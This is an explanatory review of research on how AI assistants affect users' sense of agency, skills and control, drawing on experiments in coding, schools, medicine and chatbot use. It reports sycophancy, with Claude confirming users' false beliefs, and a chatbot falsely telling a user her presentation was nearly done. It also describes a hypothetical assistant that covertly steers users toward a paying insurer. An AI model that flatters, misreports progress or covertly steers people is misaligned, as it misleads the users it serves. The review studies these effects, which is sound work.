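A message then showed whether the aircraft had avoided the other plane. People estimated the delay between engaging the new heading and seeing the message. After each set of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The delay seemed longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation.

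The first three levels are the most informative because people ended each trial by pressing the same button. The difference between these levels must come from the earlier steps, so choosing and preparing an action, as well as carrying it out, seem to contribute to the sense of agency. At the fourth level, people pressed nothing and timed the delay from a green light and a sound, so this level is harder to compare with the others. The level of automation did not significantly affect estimates of the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

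The lower ratings were accurate, since people really did contribute less at each level. They could also see exactly which steps they had performed.

Help with a single movement is harder to separate from one's own effort. In a second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 24 people used a mouse to hit one of two targets while software pulled the pointer towards the nearest one. Hitting a target caused a beep after a short delay, and people estimated how long the delay was. A negative error means the delay seemed shorter than it was, which the researchers interpreted as a stronger sense of agency.

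| Help from the software | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | −17 ms |
| Mild | −16 ms |
| Medium | +10 ms |
| High | +5 ms |

Only the change from mild to medium was significant. People's comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so noticing help may not be enough to weaken the feeling of agency. With high help, the pointer kept moving to the target even if the person's hand stopped, yet the estimates were no worse than with medium help. Coyle and colleagues suggest that software may be able to help up to a tipping point without reducing agency. Testing four levels of help can't show exactly where that point is.

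Kong and colleagues warn that people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so an error in judging an interval is evidence of binding only when compared with a suitable baseline, such as an involuntary press. Coyle's pointing experiment had no such baseline, and a pointer that speeds up by itself might change people's sense of time without changing their sense of agency.

The help was meant to make the task easier, but the paper gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Research on robots offers clearer evidence of a trade-off. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Collier and colleagues, which found that making a robot more autonomous made it better at grasping objects but reduced the user's sense of agency.

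### Instructing a computer

People increasingly tell a computer what they want and leave it to act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on whether people feel that they are acting when they do this.

The first study analysed data from 35 people. Pressing a key caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and then a square on the screen moved that way. In some trials people pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their direction. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. People estimated the gap between each event and the next. They underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Their errors for the gap between the beep and the voice were close to zero on average.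 The kind of key they pressed made no difference.

The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, left out the beep and replaced the square with a game character that gained or lost ten points by moving left or right. People again underestimated the first gap, now between the key press and the voice, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. Didion and colleagues also asked people to what extent they had caused the character to move. After pressing arrow keys, people mostly said they had caused the movement. After pressing the space bar, they mostly said they had not, whether they had won or lost points.

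Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to their instruction, but not over the final outcome. They also conclude that people still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The evidence for specificity is stronger than the evidence for meaning, because neither experiment tested whether meaning affects these judgements. The first didn't ask for judgements, and in the second the outcome always affected the score.

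The judgements are also accurate if "caused" means influencing the direction. An arrow key determined which way the character moved, while the space bar only made it move. By the empowerment measures, the choice between two arrows gives one bit of control over the direction, and the space bar gives none.

The finding about immediate feelings is less secure, for three reasons:

- People never estimated the whole time between their key press and the final movement. They estimated the time between the voice and the movement, neither of which was their own action.
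- Nobody simply watched the voice and the movement without giving an instruction, so we don't know how long that gap normally seems.
- The main analysis used what was left of each error after a correction for the length of the gap. Such leftovers average about zero across all the gaps, so if one gap comes out shorter than expected, another tends to come out longer. (Didion and colleagues say that the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern.)

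The results match a 2014 experiment by Pfister and colleagues with two people. The person who gave the signal showed binding for the partner's action, but not for its effect.

The way people give instructions may also affect their sense of agency. Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) found that it was weaker with voice commands than with a keyboard (*Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*).

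If Helen tells her assistant to cancel an insurance policy, she may not feel that she is cancelling it, though she would probably say that she is if asked. Didion and colleagues therefore suggest adding friction, so that people stop and think about their responsibility. The assistant could name the policy and the date her cover will end, and ask her to confirm. The researchers caution that people may experience instructions with serious consequences differently from those in their simple game.

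### Writing and creating with AI

AI tools can improve people's work while making it feel less like their own. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) had 12 people in Japan reply to formal emails. The participants wrote some replies unaided. For others, they wrote instructions and an AI drafted the reply. For the rest, the AI generated multiple-choice questions from the incoming email and drafted a reply from their answers. The participants could edit every draft.

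With the questions, people replied fastest, found replying least tiring, and were most satisfied with how they had completed the task. Independent raters also judged these replies better than the unaided ones. Yet people had a weaker sense of having written the replies, and felt less in control of the content, than with either of the other methods.

Other research suggests that people's sense of ownership depends on how much they contribute and when. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes earlier findings that people feel less ownership of a text the less of it they write, and that AI suggestions of whole paragraphs may improve the writing but reduce ownership. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing supportive messages to people with mental health problems, one participant felt surest that a reply was their own when they wrote it first and then used the AI to strengthen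 it. Another had mostly edited the AI's work and would have preferred the AI to edit theirs.

Researchers have also found several ways to design tools that preserve or strengthen these feelings:

- **Making suggestions easy to decline:** in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people felt in control because they could write their own text and choose whether to accept help.
- **Asking for more input:** *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites evidence that making writers give more detailed instructions partly offsets the loss of ownership.
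- **Attaching comments to passages:** *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers feel more agency and ownership when the AI's comments refer to specific parts of their text.
- **Showing who wrote what:** a system described in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* increased agency and ownership by tracking which text came from the AI.

Questions can also help, although they reduced felt control in the email study. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) tested a Google DeepMind tool that shows its assumptions before it produces an image, story or video. If a user asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party, the tool shows what the user mentioned and what it has added, such as a patio. It then asks about details still undecided, and users can choose an answer or leave the decision to the AI.

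All eight participants said that these questions gave them more agency than the AI tools they normally used. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant an increase, the tool as a whole averaged 4.1 for agency and 3.9 for control, but only 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship (willingness to take public credit). One participant had chosen from so many options that they no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. The participants worked at the same institution as the researchers, and the study had no comparison group, so the ratings are only suggestive.

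The two studies may disagree because the questions replaced different things. In the email study, they replaced instructions people would otherwise have written themselves. In the creative tool, people had already written a request, and the questions let them make decisions the AI would otherwise have made. If so, Helen's assistant should ask about things it would otherwise assume, such as whether she wants to accept a partial refund, but let her describe the problem in her own words.

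People may even feel in control of a machine that acts alone if they decided how it should act. Yang, Patel and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate their sense of agency from 1 to 5. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how much lower the ratings were than for a robot that the user steers directly.

| Robot | Difference in sense of agency |
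|---|---|
| Acts alone, as the user taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | −1.88 |
| Operated remotely by a professional | −2.00 |

Following someone else's program reduced the imagined sense of agency more than acting alone did. However, the description of the robot taught by its user also mentioned a controller for taking over if the robot did something wrong, which may account for some of that robot's advantage. People might also respond differently to a real robot.

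### When a steered choice feels free

Stage magicians produce the opposite error. In a technique called forcing, they control a spectator's choice or its result while the spectator feels free to choose. For example, a magician may ask which colour of card is "safe", red or black, as *Would you be impressed* (2024) describes. If the spectator says red, the magician keeps the red cards because they are safe from being discarded. If she says black, the magician removes the black cards because they are safe from being picked. The red cards stay either way:

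ΔP = P(red stays, given "red") − P(red stays, given "black") = 1 − 1 = 0

The spectator made a real choice between two words, but it had no effect on the cards. People can keep believing they have a free choice even after seeing such a trick several times.

Other forcing techniques influence the choice itself. A magician can flick through a deck and show one card for slightly longer than the rest. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (2015) reports that this can strongly affect which card people pick, even when they don't notice the manipulation. An object's position can also affect whether people choose it. In 1894, the psychologist Alfred Binet observed that most people offered three objects in a row take the middle one, according to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (2020).

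Toida explains forcing by separating agency over a decision, an action and an outcome. A spectator who takes the card that the magician wanted her to take has moved her own hand and got the card she reached for. Nothing in the movement conflicts with her brain's predictions, so according to the comparator model, she has no reason to suspect that someone influenced her decision. Intentional binding can't reveal the influence either, because it concerns the link between an action and its effect, not where the decision came from.

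Toida points out that everyday choices can be steered too, because defaults and the order of options affect what people choose. A person's feeling that a choice was her own doesn't rule out that someone steered it, as with Helen's preference for the insurer that secretly paid her assistant's maker.

Success can also mislead people about their agency. Toida cites experiments in which people performed nearly identical actions but felt more agency when they then heard that they had succeeded. Similarly, frequent success makes people overestimate their control in games of chance.

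Felt agency is therefore most informative when people can see who did what, as in the flight simulator. It can be too low when something else carries out their instructions, and too high when the influence on them is hidden. A low rating might be a sign that users no longer take part in choosing or preparing what gets done. Designers can't use a high rating to determine whether users' choices have any effect, or what shaped those choices.

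Designers can test directly whether Helen's answers matter by changing one and seeing whether the assistant does anything different. They can also test whether the assistant steers people like her by randomly varying how it presents the options. Suppose 50% of users choose an insurer when it appears in the middle of a list of three, but only 30% do when it appears at the end. Moving it to the middle then raises its chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, even if every user sincerely reports having chosen freely.

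## What does AI assistance do to competence and to belief in one's own ability?

The sense of agency concerns the moment of acting, but an AI assistant can also have lasting effects on what people can do without it and what they believe they can do. A person's results with the assistant don't reveal either effect. For example, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes an experiment in which software engineers with a coding assistant finished a task twice as fast as engineers without one. This doesn't show whether the engineers would later be better or worse at writing such a program alone.

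### Where self-efficacy comes from

Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task, affects whether people attempt the task and how long they persist. Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, describes four sources of it:

- **Mastery experience:** Helen writes to her insurer and gets her refund.
- **Vicarious experience:** she sees someone much like her do it.
- **Persuasion:** a friend tells her that she writes well enough to do it.
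- **Physical state:** she feels calm when she sits down to write, and takes this as a sign that she can cope.

Bandura considers mastery experience the strongest source of self-efficacy, because it rests on what people have done. He and his colleagues tried several treatments on people with severe snake phobias. People's self-efficacy rose more when they dealt with snakes themselves, with help at first, than when they watched someone else do it. The therapists then had people manage without help, to confirm that the ability was their own.

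Whether success raises self-efficacy depends on how people interpret it. Some of the patients became more confident with each task they completed, while others completed several more tasks with no change in confidence. A few lost confidence after succeeding because they had noticed something new to be afraid of.

An AI assistant can provide three of the four sources quite easily. It can show Helen a good letter, tell her she could write one, and calm her down. But if it writes the letter for her, she misses the remaining source, mastery experience.

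### The price of proxy control

Bandura doesn't regard proxy control (getting results through others) as a mistake. Learning to do something well takes long hours, keeping up the skill takes more, and the person in charge bears the responsibility and the risk. People often give up control to avoid these burdens.

People who hand over tasks have fewer chances to develop their own abilities, and they gain what Bandura calls "a vulnerable security that rests on the competencies and favors of others". This can reinforce the loop Skinner describes, because people who doubt their ability hand over more tasks and get less practice.

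Experiments by Suzanne Miller and colleagues support the first step of this loop. When the researchers led people to believe that they were especially good at coping with a threat, they dealt with it themselves. People led to believe that they were less skilled readily let someone else take over, which spared them the stress but passed it to that person. Because the researchers created these beliefs, the difference can't simply reflect people's real abilities.

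A capable helper may also weaken skills that people already have. Bandura describes research by Ellen Langer in which the mere presence of a very confident person made people use routine skills less well. A fluent AI assistant might have the same effect, though Langer studied people's reactions to other people.

### Giving up sooner after AI help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online to test what happens when AI help suddenly ends.

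In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

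The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. They answered five with or without the assistant, then three alone. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| | Solved after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
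|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. If they had excluded 26% of both groups, about 44 more people would have left the AI group. In the extreme case where those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would have vanished.

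In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of each group. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked solutions and later removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The remaining gap of six percentage points is the more reliable estimate for fractions.

The effect may also depend on how people use the assistant. Participants in the second experiment reported how they had used it:

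| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Group without AI | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored the assistant solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the group without one, although neither group had any AI help. An unused assistant is unlikely to make people better at fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, which the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal.

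The experiments also don't show that anyone lost a skill. People without AI may have done better because they had practised more, having worked through all the earlier problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. For someone who is learning, missed practice can matter as much as a lost skill, but it is easier to remedy.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping. Quick answers may change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People may also fail to find out what they are capable of, which fits Bandura's account of mastery experience. The study tested neither explanation, and some people may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. Since the session took about 15 minutes, we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over months.

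### A chatbot and a tutor in maths lessons

A longer experiment in schools found a similar pattern. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high school pupils who practised maths in the ordinary way, with an unrestricted chatbot, or with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem instead of giving them the solution. They then took an exam without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives the results relative to ordinary practice:

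| | Score during practice | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The exam showed that the chatbot had left pupils worse at working alone than if they had never used it. The guided tutor avoided this loss, but its huge advantage during practice didn't lead to a significant advantage in the exam. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools excellent.

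AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% at maths, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. ChatGPT had written the help in advance, so people couldn't ask it to do the next problem for them.

### Support workers who kept what they learned

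Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs of lasting learning among 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

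The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how people managed without it. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month handled chats hardly faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for three months were clearly faster than before. The improvement appeared only among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

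This evidence is limited because outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so the chats during them may have been unusual. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats took, not whether the customer's problem was solved.

Still, people who took the AI's answers in the fraction experiments did worst afterwards, while those who took its suggestions at the software company learned most. Tsipursky proposes that the workers learned because they could see how customers reacted and use this in the next case, whereas a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. The workers could also reuse more of the AI's help. A sentence that calms one angry customer may calm another, but a pupil who copies ½ as the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 can't use it for the next problem.

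The support workers also kept practising. They followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and the assistant normally made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. None of the studies tested which of these differences mattered.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Studying doctors is one way to test whether experts lose existing skills when they use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

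*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. But the study simply compared two periods, so different patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

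*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
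| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, those doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly either.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors did worse with patients they saw without AI while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their study also can't rule out a substantial loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

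Training with AI might even improve later work without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors may have learned to look more carefully, since they also seemed to spend longer on each examination. But with only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily come from individual talent.

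What people do while they have AI help seems to matter at least as much as their experience. These results don't fit a rule that AI helps beginners and harms experts, because the pupils with the unrestricted chatbot were beginners too. An endoscopist still has to steer the camera and judge every marked spot, whereas a pupil who copies an answer need not think about the problem.

### Do skill and self-belief move together?

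In Bandura's experiments with snake-phobic patients, the more a treatment raised their self-efficacy, the more they could generally do when tested. The patients had faced snakes themselves or learned from others how to cope, and the tests measured what they could do alone.

When people use an AI assistant, their belief in their ability could more easily diverge from their actual ability, depending on whom they credit for the results. If Helen credits the assistant with her refunds, she may come to doubt that she could get one herself, even if she still writes as well as ever. If she credits herself, her self-efficacy may rise while her skill stays the same or declines.

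An experiment with 342 Chinese students suggests that the second error can occur. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had some students answer reasoning questions alone and others consult ChatGPT before giving a final answer. Using ChatGPT made students more confident in their answers, but they accepted 62.4% of its wrong advice. A third group, who also consulted ChatGPT but had to reflect briefly before answering, accepted 39.7% of the wrong advice. They were also less inclined to credit themselves for their successes and blame something else for their mistakes.

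Confidence in an answer is different from self-efficacy, which is a person's belief about what they can do next time. Ren didn't test what students could later do alone. Liu and colleagues did, but they report no measure of self-efficacy, so neither study can show whether self-efficacy and unaided ability moved together. Ren does mention research in which AI use raised students' self-efficacy while making them more dependent on AI.

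Too much self-efficacy can get in the way of learning. Bandura cites a study by Gavriel Salomon in which children who felt sure they could learn put little effort into material they thought was easy, and learned poorly from it. If an assistant makes a task look easy, Helen may see no reason to learn it properly. Bandura thinks people learn best when they have some doubt about whether they know enough, but perform best when they are confident they can use what they know.

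### Does it matter if people lose a skill?

Few people worry that they have become slow at long division, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. By the same reasoning, Helen could safely forget how to write to her insurer if her assistant always did it well. Whether this reasoning holds depends on several conditions.

The assistant has to be available when Helen needs it. Suppose she has 20 disputed claims a year. The assistant wins 90% of the claims it handles. Of the claims she handles herself, Helen wins 60% if she is in practice and 30% if she isn't. To stay in practice, she has to handle four claims a year herself. The table shows how many claims she can expect to win.

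| | Delegates whenever she can | Keeps in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant unavailable for one claim | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Assistant unavailable all year | 6 | 12 |

In a normal year, Helen has about one fewer successful claim if she practices. If the assistant is unavailable for the whole year, practice gives her six more. On average, practice is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the assistant for a year is above about 13%. The true threshold is probably higher, because she would regain some skill during a year without the assistant. If outages are only occasional, she is clearly better off letting her skill fade. The case for practice is stronger when a single failure would be disastrous, as it might be for a doctor or a pilot.

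The tool also has to do the whole job at least as well as the person would. In the Norwegian study, experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so there was no gain to offset any loss of skill. The result depended on the doctor as well as the AI, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into the camera's view.

Somebody must be able to notice when the tool is wrong. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, who did better with AI on 18 consulting tasks within its abilities. On a problem that the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, people using AI were 19% less likely to find the right solution than people working alone. Newer systems may solve that problem, but they will make other mistakes. If Helen no longer knows what a good claim looks like, she may not notice that the assistant has left out her strongest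 argument. She could get a second opinion from another person, or from an AI system that doesn't make the same mistakes.

Finally, other skills must not depend on the one she loses. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils need fractions to learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers on the school experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well. The argument for letting a skill go is therefore much weaker for children than for adults. Adults can probably relearn something they once understood, but children who never learned it may not know what they are missing.

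Even when these conditions hold, people may want to keep a skill because they enjoy it or take pride in it. They can do so without giving up much if an assistant helps. Helen could draft some of her letters herself and have the assistant check them before she sends them. This would take her longer, but she would get practice and still lose few refunds. As she improved, the assistant could point out fewer problems and let her find the rest, much as Bandura's therapists withdrew their help once their patients could manage.

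## Do people notice when an AI system reduces their control?

If people could tell when an assistant was reducing their control, they could use it less, and designers could find out by asking them. Helen would notice that she can no longer dispute a bank charge the first time she had to do it alone, but she might never notice that the assistant had given her a false idea of what her bank allows or talked her into a complaint she didn't really want to make.

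### Feeling more capable with a chatbot

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their experiences with AI, then were interviewed for about two hours at home or at work. The researchers used "agency" to mean a general feeling of being able to shape one's life, which is closer to perceived control than to the momentary sense of agency that psychologists test with button presses and tones.

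Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, usually in more than one way:

| Ability | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Completing tasks | A man sent the chatbot a photo of a broken door to find out what a part was called. |
| Thinking clearly | A man organised his thoughts about philosophy. |
| Managing emotions | A woman calmed down enough to think clearly when she was angry. |
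| Dealing with people | A salesman prepared for interviews by analysing the other person's personality. |
| Dealing with institutions | The parent of an autistic boy learned enough to judge the clinicians' expertise. |

Participants generally didn't feel that AI helped them influence the job market, the government or AI itself, and many worried about AI's effects on society.

Participants noticed when the AI made mistakes, but this rarely changed how they used it. A business owner whom the paper calls Rhonda asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users judge a chatbot more by how capable they feel when they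 use it than by its reliability.

Some participants also suspected they were losing skills. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and feared he was "getting dumb". His worry is reasonable, given that pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam. But participants with such worries did not plan to change their habits.

People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with close friends and many interests, used AI mainly to save time at work. Chatbots may be most helpful to people who have little other support. But someone like Angela also has fewer people who might notice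 if the chatbot gave her bad advice.

Confidence also affected how people responded when a chatbot failed them. Lila, who had long doubted herself, spent hours revising emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for wasting time. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot when the first one got stuck. People who blame themselves for a chatbot's failures are unlikely to notice that the chatbot is the problem.

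These interviews can't establish whether people had more control, since Angela's manager might have been fired anyway. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI every day, so they would have missed those who had found it unhelpful and stopped using it. They don't report how many participants held each view. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the research. Beacock and colleagues themselves say some of the gains may be illusory.

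Survey wording can also hide a loss of control. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that positively worded questions can make a negative effect look neutral. If a survey asks Helen whether her assistant makes her feel more in control and she disagrees, her answer doesn't show whether she feels no change or a loss.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

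A better test is to compare people's impressions with their measured performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save about 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved about 20%.

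Experience had therefore reduced the programmers' 43-point error by only about 4 points. They were in much the same position as the customer who always appeals to her insurer, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps. In an earlier experiment, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a standard task 56% faster, but estimated the gain at about 35%. Both errors would make sense if people had little evidence and kept their estimates close to what they had expected.

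*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, in which the slowdown did not recur. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, but both probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

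Programmers' predictions in the follow-up were at least partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI made them 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. AI has also improved since then. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

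It's less clear whether people now judge AI's effects on their work more accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

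Speed is easier to judge than control, because anyone can check it with a clock. If experienced programmers can be wrong about whether an assistant makes them faster, Helen could easily be wrong about whether hers gives her more control.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They say that a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that any of three things is true. Suppose Helen's neighbour has stopped answering her messages:

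- **Their beliefs about reality are inaccurate.** The assistant agrees with Helen that he is avoiding her, when he is in hospital.
- **Their value judgements don't reflect their own values.** The assistant tells her that he doesn't deserve her friendship, and she accepts this although she values forgiveness.
- **Their actions don't fit their values.** The assistant writes him a cold letter, and she sends it although it isn't what she would have wanted to say.

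Unlike channel capacity, this definition doesn't depend on how many options a person has. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of the three problems, so Helen isn't disempowered just because she has forgotten how to write to her insurer. But false beliefs can also reduce her control in the ordinary sense, because they may lead her to choose actions that don't work.

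Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a person values or what they do next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a doubtful belief or a user handing over a moral judgement. They compare this to a doctor's great influence over a patient's treatment and understanding of the illness. That influence harms the patient only if the doctor misuses it. Similarly, a user who lets Claude write a difficult message may get the message they wanted.

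Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At this rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. Users often invited the problem by asking Claude to confirm their suspicions, tell them who was right or write a complete message for them to send. False beliefs arose more often because Claude agreed too readily than because it made something up.

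The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of disempowerment involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%, but none involving value judgements. The true figures are probably higher, because people may not realise anything went wrong, or may not return to tell Claude.

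All these rates are approximate. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but a difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

### What users approve of

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and compared approval with the average:

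| Conversations with | Approval |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs of actual false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of actual distorted value judgements | Well below average |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | Well below average |

The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers looked for regret as one of the signs. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and then felt that the words weren't their own. They knew something was wrong and gave low ratings. Most users with false beliefs continued to hold them, even after ending relationships or confronting people because of them. Since they didn't recognise the beliefs as false, they had no reason to give a thumbs down.

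The ratings don't prove that people like being disempowered. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. People may give a thumbs up because Claude helped them with something important. However, the pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't come only from users rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about software.

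This matters because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. They often build a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. Suppose 80% of users approve when an assistant agrees that their neighbour is avoiding them, and 70% approve when it suggests other explanations. Training on these ratings would favour agreement, even if most of the neighbours were ill or busy.

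Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. The model therefore didn't share the bias towards disempowering replies found in users' ratings, but it didn't select against those replies either.

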